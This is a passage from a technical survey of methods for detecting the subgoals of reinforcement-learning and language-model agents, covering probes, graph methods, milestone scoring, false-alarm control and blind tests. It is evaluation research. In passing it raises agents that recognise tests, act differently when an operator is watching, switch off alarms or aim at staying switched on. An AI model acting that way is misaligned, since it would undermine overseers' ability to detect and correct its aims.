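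These failures don't prove that the models ignore the information. A large model may store it in many places, so changing one copy has little effect. Until an intervention works, though, the evidence shows only that the information is present.

### Combining detectors, probes and interventions

A detector could supply the guesses that probes need, and probes and interventions could then test what it flags. On the 19-cell floor with a locked door, the procedure might go like this:

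1. Run a detector on the agent's own behaviour. Suppose it flags the key and the doorway.
2. Train a probe to predict, before the first move, whether the agent will pick up the key. Use many floors, with the key and the goal in different places and the door sometimes open, and compare the probe with one that receives only the floor plan.
3. Change the activations so that the probe predicts no pickup, and see whether the agent leaves the key alone. Repeat this with random changes of the same size.
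4. Leave the planned pickup as it is, and change the network's representation of the door from locked to open. If the planned pickup disappears, the agent is treating the key as a means.

Step 4 is an internal version of unlocking the door. The evaluator doesn't have to change anything the agent can see, so the agent may find the test harder to recognise. But the step requires a working intervention on a second concept, and that intervention might disturb other parts of the network.

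Researchers have carried out parts of this procedure. Bush and colleagues completed steps 2 and 3 for planned routes, and did an external version of step 4 by adding and removing walls. Kobayashi and colleagues found candidates automatically and showed that some influence behaviour. Arghal and colleagues tested the key by changing the grid. They also probed the model separately, but not for the key. None of these studies tested a subgoal detector's output with probes and interventions.

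Most probes will still depend on a human guess. Bush and colleagues suggest that in Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a researcher could probe for the bricks the agent plans to remove over the next ten hits. A detector could suggest particular states, but a researcher would still have to choose bricks as the unit and ten hits as the horizon. A poor score would then be hard to interpret. The agent might have no such plan, or it might store the plan in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect, as GPT-OSS-20B seems to do with its map of the grid.

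## Large state spaces and language-model agents

The graph methods need a list of states, which nobody can write for most agents of interest. With one key, the 19-cell floor has 27 states. Each extra object that the agent can pick up or leave behind roughly doubles the number, so 20 such objects would give about 20 million. Klissarov and Machado (2023), in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, note that the spectral methods need a matrix with a row and a column for every state, and that the computing time for its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of states. For 20 million states, the matrix would have 400 trillion entries.

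A further problem with agents that work through websites or other text is that their states may never repeat. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of a web agent as the current page plus every action so far, so two runs that diverge can never reach the same state afterwards. On the 19-cell floor, this definition would split the doorway into three separate nodes, one for each shortest route to it, and none of them would appear in every run.

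Researchers work around these problems by mapping only the area near the agent, training a network to estimate the eigenvectors, or merging similar observations into one node.

### Mapping only the area nearby

Luss and colleagues took the first approach in their larger games, but even a local map can become large. Four actions allow 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, and the 18 actions of an Atari game allow 34 million.

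A local map can reveal a bottleneck, but only if the evaluator builds it near the bottleneck. On the 19-cell floor, a map of everything within three moves of the starting corner contains eight cells and no doorway. A map of everything within three moves of the cell just before the doorway contains 14 cells, and the doorway is the only link between nine of them and the other four.

A map of only nearby states can also include a means without its purpose. When the door is locked, a map of everything within five moves of the start includes the key but not the doorway, so it doesn't show what the key is for. Distances in real games are much longer. Lintunen and Machado estimate in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) that an agent needs about 70 decisions to reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge and about 600 to get an important item in Private Eye.

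### Estimating the eigenvectors with a network

A neural network can learn from screen images to estimate the Laplacian's eigenvectors, which give neighbouring states similar numbers. It trains on pairs of screens that appeared close together in recorded runs, and learns to give both screens similar outputs. Without any other requirement, it could do this by giving every screen the same number.

Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023), in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, deal with this in the augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective (ALLO):

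max over β, min over e: Σ ⟨eᵢ, Leᵢ⟩ + Σ βⱼₖ (⟨eⱼ, eₖ⟩ − δⱼₖ) + b Σ (⟨eⱼ, eₖ⟩ − δⱼₖ)²

Here eᵢ is the network's i-th output, and ⟨eⱼ, eₖ⟩ is the average product of outputs j and k over the recorded observations. The first sum measures how much each output changes between neighbouring observations. The other two sums cover every pair with k no greater than j. The target δⱼₖ is 1 when j equals k and 0 otherwise, so these sums penalize outputs that have the wrong size or overlap. Training adjusts the multipliers β to enforce the targets, and b sets the strength of the squared penalty.

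When ALLO adjusts output j, it treats the earlier output k as fixed. Otherwise, mixtures of the eigenvectors would score just as well as the eigenvectors themselves, and a mixture might change fastest somewhere other than the doorway. Gomez and colleagues show that treating k as fixed makes the true eigenvectors the only stable solution.

Lintunen and Machado used ALLO in Wayfarer, an agent that learns Atari games from the screen. Its network has six outputs. The first corresponds to the trivial solution, and each of the other five gives the agent two eigenoptions, one for each direction. In Montezuma's Revenge, Wayfarer's median score over five runs was 5,108, compared with 4,753 for a human reference player. Two standard agents without options, Rainbow and IQN, had median scores of 0.

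The researchers looked for the pixels that most affected the network's outputs to find out what it had learned. These included pixels showing keys, doors, skulls and laser gates, as we would expect if the network had found bottlenecks without a graph. But in Freeway, a version trained on the raw screen mainly tracked the two slowest cars, which the agent can't influence. The researchers fixed this by also training the network to predict which action the agent had taken between two screens. Its smoothest output then followed the chicken's position on the road.

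That fix could cause problems when diagnosing an agent's subgoals. The extra training discourages the network from representing things the agent can't control, such as a gap in the traffic or whether an operator is watching, and the subgoals may depend on those things.

The network also provides no nodes or edges, so an evaluator can't count routes or cut the graph. They can only look for places where the outputs change sharply, and five outputs may miss a small bottleneck inside one room. The outputs depend on the policy that produced the recordings, which is an advantage here because an evaluator wants results that depend on the agent, although Klissarov and Machado mention this dependence as a common criticism of Laplacian methods.

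Looking at which options an agent uses may not help much in detecting its subgoals. Lintunen and Machado found that Wayfarer preferred options soon after discovering a room, then relied more on single actions as the room became familiar. A fully trained agent might therefore use few options in the places it knows best.

### Eight runs merged into one graph

For language-model agents, researchers usually merge observations. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *MileGPO* to train agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. The agent attempts each task eight times. A program converts each observation to a standard form and treats matching observations as the same node, however the agent got there. In both environments, about 74% of moves start from a node that several attempts share.

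An earlier method, GraphGPO, gives each move credit according to how close it brings the agent to success. In WebShop, this produces a tie for 72.7% of the pairs of moves that start from the same state. MileGPO tries to break these ties by finding milestones. The first version of a state's milestone score is

S(v) = max(p(v) − p, 0) + m(v) + 0.25 C(v)

where p(v) is the success rate of the runs that visit state v, and p is the success rate of all eight runs. Coverage, m(v), is the share of successful runs that visit v. Connectivity, C(v), is the number of edges at v divided by the highest number at any state on a successful run.

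Suppose the agent has to buy a blue shirt in size small, and four of its eight runs succeed. All eight open the right product page. Four then select "small", and three of those succeed. Two select "blue" first, and one succeeds. The other two buy the shirt immediately and fail. If the product page has six edges and the page with "small" selected has three, the scores are:

| State | Success-rate gain | Coverage | Connectivity | Score |
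|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small" selected | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 1.125 |
| Product page, nothing selected | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 4/4 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 | 1.25 |

A failed run only lowers a state's score, whereas in diverse density it can rule the state out. But the product page, which every run visits, still scores higher than the choice of size.

MileGPO also looks for traps among the states that only failed runs visit. A trap's score is

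max(q(v) − q, 0) + 0.25 f(v) L(v)

where q(v) and q are failure rates, f(v) is the share of failed runs that visit the state, and L(v) is how often each visiting run returns to it, on average. Suppose two of the four failed runs open the reviews of another shirt and each returns to them once. That page scores 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.625. The first part is the same for every trap in a task, because every run that visits one fails, so only the second part can distinguish between traps.

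The method gives extra credit for moves towards milestones and subtracts a smaller amount for moves towards traps. Before doing so, it adjusts the milestone scores by comparing moves from the same state. In the example, selecting "small" leads to success 75% of the time. The other two moves from the product page succeed 50% and 0% of the time, for an average of 25%, so selecting "small" has an advantage of 0.5. The final score is

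S(v) × (1 + advantage + progress)

where progress mainly measures whether the move brings the agent closer to success, and MileGPO scales both added terms so that the largest in the task is 1. Suppose the largest advantage is already 1, and no run did anything on the results page except open the product page. The product page then has an advantage of 0. If both states have the same progress score, the page with "small" selected now ranks higher.

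Qian and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't estimate cause and effect, and one of their examples shows why. The agent had to buy a green shirt with a youth fit, in extra small, for less than $40. Two runs bought the same $16.99 shirt in the right colour and size. The run that also selected "youth" succeeded, and the other failed. The failed run had also searched in the wrong price range, and its search received a lower milestone score. But both searches had listed the right shirt, so the difference between them doesn't explain the failure.

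### Useful for training

Qian and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters using each version of the method. The ALFWorld column shows success on tasks unlike those in training.

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Unweighted milestones | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Milestones weighted by score | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

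Unweighted milestones did slightly worse than no milestones, so a state isn't a useful milestone just because it appears on a successful run. Weighting the milestones and comparing moves helped in both environments.

The advantage over GraphGPO is less certain. Each figure averages three tests of a single trained model, and the ALFWorld test has only 134 tasks, so a gain of 3.1 points is about four tasks. The GraphGPO figures come from Qian and colleagues' reproduction. The original GraphGPO paper reported 78.65% on WebShop, almost the same as MileGPO's score.

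Even a large gain would show only that the milestones are useful for training. As with diverse density, the scores depend on a definition of success that may not match the agent's aim.

Training on milestones might also change what an agent values. With standard potential-based shaping, an agent gains reward as it approaches a milestone and loses that reward when it moves away, so the best policy stays the same. MileGPO gives credit for approaching a milestone but doesn't remove it when the agent leaves. Marklund and colleagues showed that even a small reward for a means can make an agent pursue that means as an end. Qian and colleagues didn't test whether this happened to their agents.

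### A graph built for diagnosis

*TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to study how agents succeed and fail. It analyses 7,329 runs by five language models on 427 tasks, including fixing software bugs, searching the web and using a command line.

For each task, the method pools the runs of all five models and labels every step with details such as the tool, the type of command, the file involved and the kind of response. Rarer labels have more weight. The similarity of two steps is the total weight of the labels they share divided by the total weight of all the labels on either step. The method then builds a graph that links two steps if each is among the other's six nearest neighbours, and divides it into densely connected blocks. Because the edges represent similarity, a narrow point between two blocks marks a change of activity and needn't be a state that every route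 passes through.

Nian and colleagues then use the runs' results to mark some blocks as productive cores and others as traps. They record whether each run reaches a core, enters a trap, or recovers by reaching a core after a trap. In SWE-bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks, successful runs recovered 11 percentage points more often than failed runs. In τ²-bench, where agents follow company policies while using software, successful runs entered traps 40 percentage points less often than failed runs.

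They also compare each model with the average of all five on the same tasks, which serves as the reference policy in the excess measure described earlier. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached cores 9.8 points more often than average, and Qwen3-Next 9.2 points less often. Because cores are places where runs tend to succeed, this comparison mostly measures the models' skill and gives little evidence about their aims.

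Two annotators checked whether the blocks and regions made sense:

- They judged 84.8% of pairs of steps from the same block to be similar, compared with 40.2% of pairs from different blocks.
- They found a change of strategy or phase at 82 of 100 narrow points.
- They judged 34% of core blocks to be productive progress, compared with 16% of trap blocks.
- They judged 36% of trap blocks to be exploration.

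The blocks therefore seem more reliable than the labels "core" and "trap". Nian and colleagues say the regions describe past runs and don't predict success. They also note that they had only about four runs per model for each task, and their labels may miss fine differences in meaning.

In a follow-up experiment, they watched for new bug-fixing runs that reached a state resembling an earlier trap. Making the model's output more random from that point raised the share of bugs fixed from 40.4% to 43.5%. But they didn't try this at ordinary points in a run, so it isn't clear that the traps had anything to do with the improvement.

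### Milestones labelled by a language model

Another approach is to ask a language model for the milestones. For each web task, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the task description and the current page and had it list the milestones. The same model then checked which milestones the agent had completed. Training with these milestones raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B, a smaller open model, on a web benchmark from 6.4% to 43.0%.

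When a trained agent completed every milestone on the list, it succeeded 79% of the time. But in 40% of its successful runs, it left at least one milestone incomplete, even though its training had rewarded it for completing them. The lists still measured progress fairly well. If we pick a successful run and a failed run at random, the successful one has completed a larger share of its milestones about 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

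A language model can also label runs after they finish. *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (Luo, Beechey and colleagues, 2026) uses one to divide a phone agent's actions into subgoals and describe the intention behind each. In one example, the agent scrolled repeatedly through a list of apps, and the model labelled this "Find Google Play Store". Giving the agent a memory of these subgoals raised its success rate on 13 phone tasks from 34.2% to 45.3%. The labels are useful, but they may not match how the agent represented its behaviour.

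In *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model builds a map of milestones for text adventures and websites, such as "collect the brass lantern", with links showing which ones must come first. The model later removes duplicates, corrects prerequisites that turn out to be wrong, and adds milestones for things the agent noticed but never tried. The added milestones are good suggestions for future runs, but they can't be subgoals that the agent has already pursued.

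In all these methods, the labels reflect the labelling model's understanding of the task. Given the locked-door version of the 19-cell floor, it would probably produce the same label, "get the key, open the door, reach the goal", for the planner, the key-seeker and the memorizer. If the door were open, it might still label the key-seeker's detour as preparation for opening the door, because keys are usually used to open doors. An evaluator can use the labels, like a list of suspected drives, only as hypotheses to test.

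### What counts as the same state

Merging observations means choosing which differences to ignore, and that choice can create a bottleneck. Nian and colleagues show two agent steps from a bug-fixing task that displayed different parts of the same file. One part defined Morse code, and the other contained functions for the Vigenère cipher. TraceGraph put both steps in the same block because they shared a rare label, the file's name. If every run opened that file at some point, the block would look like a bottleneck even if the runs had read different code for different reasons.

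Merging can also hide a bottleneck. If a program identified WebShop pages by product alone, the page with "youth" selected and the page without it would become one node. The two runs that bought the green shirt would then appear to buy it from the same state, and the graph would not show the step that separated success from failure. Merging similar phone screenshots could cause the same problem. Luo and colleagues merge screens when a similarity score reaches 0.9, and they acknowledge that visual similarity is a less reliable guide to meaning in changing displays such as video players.

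In the locked version of the 19-cell floor, if the state records only the agent's position, the graph shrinks from 27 nodes to 19 and looks the same as when the door is open. The key's betweenness falls from about 147 to 3, the same as any other outer corner's.

Merging can also hide differences in the information available to the agent. MileGPO's agent receives its two most recent steps as well as the current observation, but the graph records only the observation. The agent can therefore reach the same node in two runs with different information, which can justify different actions.

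An evaluator can test for these problems by repeating the analysis with finer and coarser definitions of a state. If a candidate appears only under a coarse definition, the evaluator can read the merged observations to check whether they belong together. If it appears only under a fine definition, as the key does, the coarse definition may have left out something the agent needs.

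## False alarms, missed subgoals and how to measure them

Most of a detector's flags can be wrong, even with a sensible definition of a state, because subgoals are rare. Suppose an environment has 10,000 states, 10 of which are subgoals of the agent, and a detector flags 90% of the subgoals and 1% of the other states. It flags 9 subgoals and about 100 other states, so only about 8% of its flags are right.

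A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged states, would keep about 8 of the real subgoals and 1 false alarm. About 89% of the remaining flags would be right, although the two tests together would miss nearly 2 of the 10 subgoals. The second test can be a slow one, such as unlocking a door and running the agent again, because it covers only 109 states.

This calculation assumes that the two tests make independent errors. Betweenness and Q-Cut both look for narrow places in a map, so both could flag a doorway that the agent never needs. If the second test removed only half of the false alarms, about 14% of the remaining flags would be correct. Following up with an experiment on the agent therefore helps more than adding a second detector of the same kind.

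### Where to set the threshold

In their 2004 work on relative novelty, Şimşek and Barto treated subgoal discovery as a diagnostic test with two kinds of error. Their method flags a state if

P(scores | subgoal) / P(scores | other state) > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (number of other states / number of subgoals)

They set both ratios on the right to 100, so the scores had to favour "subgoal" by 10,000 to 1. They treated false alarms as worse than misses because an agent with a badly chosen subgoal keeps going there until it learns that the place is useless. In diagnosis, misses are more likely to be the worse error, because a miss could leave a dangerous aim undetected, while a false alarm leads to one more experiment.

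The table shows the effect of changing the costs. It uses their calibration from the two-room grid and assumes 100 scores for each state.

| Relative cost | High scores needed, of 100 | Subgoals found, of 10 | False alarms among 1,000 other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm costs 100 times as much | 7 | 5.7 | 0.002 |
| Equal | 5 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| Miss costs 100 times as much | 3 | 9.8 | 19 |

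A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of subgoals caught against the share of other states flagged at every threshold. Şimşek and Barto used one to choose the cutoff for a high score.

Real detectors do worse than the table suggests. If the scores were independent and the calibration fitted every environment, the 10,000-to-1 rule would give each ordinary state at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever being flagged. But in the six-room grid, about 11 of the 15 states flagged in each run were not doorways, and about 7 of those were more than one step from a doorway. Chance can't explain that many, so the evaluator should look for systematic causes.

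### Where false alarms come from

Different controls expose different causes.

| Cause | Example | Control | Result if the flag is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is unavoidable | the only doorway | score successful runs of a random or untrained policy | the state scores just as high |
| The state is near the start or goal | the cell beside the goal | move the start and the goal | the high score moves with them |
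| The state accompanied success by chance | a corner on several successful runs | shuffle the success labels | equally high scores appear |
| An object lies on the agent's usual route | a key in that corner | use a matched map without the object | the agent visits the cell just as often |
| The detector finds structure in noise | a gap in a short random walk | run the detector in an empty room | it still flags states |

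The first control should use only successful runs. A random agent seldom crosses the 19-cell floor in eight moves, but if it can wander until it reaches the goal, it passes through the doorway every time. So flagging the doorway is not evidence that it is a subgoal of the trained agent, although it might be one.

Matched maps are useful for objects that look important, as Arghal and colleagues showed with a useless key. An empty room matters most for methods that use short recordings, because such recordings can suggest a bottleneck even in an open grid, as Şimşek and colleagues note.

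Suppose 10 of an agent's 20 runs succeed, and a state appears in 9 of the successful runs and 4 of the failed ones. If we shuffle the success labels at random, a difference at least this large in favour of success appears 2.9% of the time. Among 10,000 states that each appear in 13 runs, about 290 would therefore show such a difference by chance. A safer method is to record the highest score of any state in each shuffle, then keep only the candidates that beat 95% of those maximum scores.

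Shuffling won't rule out a state whose connection with success is real but irrelevant. If runs start in random places and have a tight time limit, those that start beside the door will succeed more often. Those starting cells will then be linked to success, although the agent did nothing to reach them. Comparing runs with the same starting point removes this problem.

A detector can also work as designed and still find something other than a subgoal. In *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) trained one network to predict an agent's return from a video of its run, and a second to hide as many frames as possible without spoiling the prediction. The frames left visible were the critical states. They tested this in a grid where the agent had to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a ball. The detector had an F1 score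 of 80.3% when compared with moments that people had labelled as critical, such as picking up the key.

The researchers then trained the detector to distinguish two policies that both reached the ball. One policy always entered an unnecessary room after picking up the key, and the detector gave its highest scores to the states in that room. The scores correctly showed where the policies differed, but the experiment gives no reason to think that anything in the room was a subgoal for the agent.

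The human labels in the first test have a similar limitation, because they describe what the task requires. The same is true of the hand-written subgoals in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which uses them to check a 14-billion-parameter language model's plans for 20 grid tasks. On average, the plans covered 54.8% of the hand-written subgoals and included 5.3 extra ones, such as "Turn left to face the wall". These scores measure how well the model understood the tasks, not how well it could identify a trained agent's aims, because the test involved no trained agent.

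### What detectors miss

If an agent switches between two equally good doorways, a method that looks for states common to all successful runs will miss both. The evaluator could score the two doorways as a pair, since every run uses one or the other. But 10,000 states make about 50 million pairs, so grouping the runs by route first, as Pandya and colleagues did, is more practical.

Other subgoals appear only in situations that the evaluator hasn't sampled. Suppose an agent fetches a spare key only when the lock jams, which happens in one run in 1,000. A sample of 300 recorded runs has a 74% chance of including no jammed lock, and the evaluator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Jamming the lock on purpose would require far fewer runs, but the evaluator would have to think of testing that situation.

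Averaging over all runs can also hide rare subgoals. If an agent switches off an alarm in 1% of its runs and the reference policy never does, the excess is only one percentage point, compared with 67 for the harmless habit of walking along the top wall. But if the alarm was within reach in only 2% of the runs, the agent switched it off half the times it could, which is a much clearer sign of a subgoal. Evaluators can look for such cases by counting opportunities as well as visits, and by following up on serious outcomes even when they are rare.

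More data won't help detect a subgoal if it is a condition to maintain, such as staying switched on, or if the evaluator has merged the important state with neighbouring states.

A detector that works on one agent may also fail on another. Liu and colleagues tested this in Pong by disturbing the agent's actions in the 30 states the detector ranked highest. The table shows how many points the agent's win rate fell, compared with disturbing 30 random frames.

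| Agent tested | Random frames | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from the detector's training | 54.9 | 77.7 | 85.9 |
| New policy, different random seed | 63.3 | 30.7 | 85.5 |
| New policy, different amount of training | 50.2 | 30.6 | 83.7 |
| New policy, different network design | 49.9 | 39.6 | 76.5 |

The detector trained on a single policy did worse on new policies than choosing frames at random. Training on several policies solved the problem, and Liu and colleagues describe the result as independent of the policy. This independence is useful for finding the moments that matter in Pong, but it does not help distinguish one agent's aims from another's.

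### Asking people for their subgoals

Researchers can check a subgoal detector on people by asking them about their subgoals. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) ran four experiments to test whether people divide tasks at bottlenecks.

In the first experiment, 40 people learned the layout of a town with ten locations by practising which ones were next to each other, without ever seeing a map. Each location had three neighbours and appeared about equally often, so the two bottleneck locations didn't stand out on either measure. The participants then chose a site for a bus stop that would let them take shortcuts on later deliveries. After adjusting for chance, the bottleneck locations were their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others.

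The bus-stop question might only show that people recognise a useful place when someone asks for one. The other experiments tested how people plan:

- Ten people learned a town with 19 locations and then selected the places on a shortest route, in any order. They tended to select the bottleneck first.
- Another 21 people judged whether a given place was on the shortest route. They answered faster when the place was the bottleneck, whether the right answer was yes or no.
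- A further 35 people solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles, some of which had two equally short solutions. In those puzzles, 17 people mostly chose the solution that crossed fewer boundaries between regions, and 7 mostly chose the other.

Most detectors agree on maps with such clear bottlenecks, so these experiments can't show which detector is best. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared several detectors on 30 randomly chosen maps of eight locations, with 806 participants.

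Each person first made 30 journeys between locations that weren't next to each other. The researchers mixed in short journeys to less-visited locations, so that the locations with the highest betweenness wouldn't simply be the ones people had visited most. They then asked about subgoals by having each person say which location they would visit along the way, which they would set as a subgoal, and which they would choose for instant teleportation.

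The table shows how much each score improved predictions of people's answers over random guessing. The figures are likelihood-ratio statistics and are comparable only within a column.

| Score | Place along the way | Subgoal | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Person's own visits | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
| Number of neighbours | 1,923 | 2,534 | 116 |
| Q-Cut (spectral version) | 1,236 | 1,504 | 1.4 |

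Betweenness was the best predictor for all three questions, and it also beat the more elaborate theories that Correa and colleagues tested, including their own and the one in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*. Q-Cut did poorly. On the first two questions, people were on average slightly less likely to choose places that Q-Cut scored highly. The statistical model using Q-Cut's scores still beat guessing, probably because it allowed their effect to differ from person to person.

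The answers are imperfect evidence. Across locations, answers to the first two questions had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.58 with the teleportation answers. Each person answered the teleportation question only once, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers also looked at earlier journeys where people had a choice of equally short routes. People had passed through the place they later named as a subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% if they had chosen among those routes at random. The difference is statistically clear but small. Correa and colleagues also note that people answered minutes after travelling and had read a hint that subgoals might help.

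These results support betweenness as a guide to how people in general divide up a map, but not as a way to diagnose an individual. They are also weak evidence about trained networks, because the participants had to travel between many pairs of places, as betweenness assumes, while many agents train for a single goal.

Correa and colleagues propose that people use subgoals to reduce the work of planning. In their simulations, the benefit depended on how the planner searched. In a simple grid, a subgoal halfway to the goal reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for a random search. So a network that plans differently from people, or doesn't plan at all, might have different subgoals on the same map.

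### Testing detectors on agents with known subgoals

Trained networks have no agreed set of true subgoals to check a detector against. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, say they know of no objective way to determine an agent's true subgoal, and suggest that researchers may have to label states by hand. Researchers could instead train agents to have particular subgoals, then check whether a detector finds them. No published study appears to have done this as a blind test on trained networks.

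The closest work to a test of subgoal detection is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* by Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), which tested whether people could identify agents' final goals. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and ghosts, the third to survive and the fourth to lose a life quickly. Then 100 people saw explanations of the agents' behaviour and chose which of the four goals each agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

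| Explanation | Correct answers, of 400 |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Image of what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Only with the video did people do clearly better than chance for all four goals. With the reward forecast, they did well on the agent that tried to lose a life, getting 50.5% correct, but it was the only one with negative rewards, so they could identify it from the minus sign. People's confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When they were very confident about an answer based on the next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

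The study shows that researchers can have trouble getting an explanation to reveal an agent's goal even when they already know the goal. But the correct goal was always one of the four options, so the test couldn't measure how often a method reports a goal that the agent doesn't have.

A study of subgoal detectors could follow these steps:

1. **Train matched agents.** In each pair, both agents use the same maps, but only one gets an extra reward for the key. Other agents should need the key as a means, cross its cell out of habit, or replay a memorized route.
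2. **Check that the training worked.** An extra reward for the key doesn't guarantee that the agent will seek it, so the researchers should test each agent with the door open. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends similar checks for language models that researchers deliberately train to show a behaviour. The behaviour should appear reliably, and the model should otherwise remain about as capable as before.
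3. **Keep the answers secret.** A second team, which doesn't know how each agent was trained, should run the detectors with thresholds fixed in advance. Both teams also need to agree on what counts as a hit. In the two-room grid, L-Cut was right in 68% of trials if only the doorway counts, and in all of them if neighbouring cells count too.
4. **Include decoys.** *HiVAE* (2026) describes a test for models that predict where someone is going, in which the route to the true destination passes near an unlikely one. The same layout could show whether a subgoal detector flags whatever the agent happens to pass.

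The answer key should record whether an agent pursued the subgoal separately from whether it succeeded at the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did this for shortcuts, so a model could be recorded as taking a shortcut even if it failed the task. They identified shortcuts using fixed rules instead of the model's written reasoning.

The study would need many agents. Suppose a detector flags the key for 18 of 20 agents that seek it and for 2 of 20 that don't. The 95% confidence interval would be 68% to 99% for the detection rate and 1% to 32% for the false-alarm rate. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 agents without the subgoal and get no false alarms.

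The result would also look better than it should, because half of the agents in the test have the subgoal. In this example, 90% of the flags are right. If only one candidate in 100 were a real subgoal, about 8% of the flags would again be right at the same error rates.

Some of the groundwork already exists. Şimşek and Barto proposed calibrating detectors on a collection of environments that have known subgoals and vary in size, layout and number of bottlenecks. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) uses agents that range from weak to strong on three suitable tasks: taxi driving, a locked door with a key, and four connected rooms. Researchers would still need to add the planted subgoals.

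A planted subgoal may be easier to detect than one that develops by itself, especially if the reward for the planted subgoal is large. The researchers could vary the size of that reward and include agents that hoard keys without being rewarded for them, like those in Langosco and colleagues' experiments.
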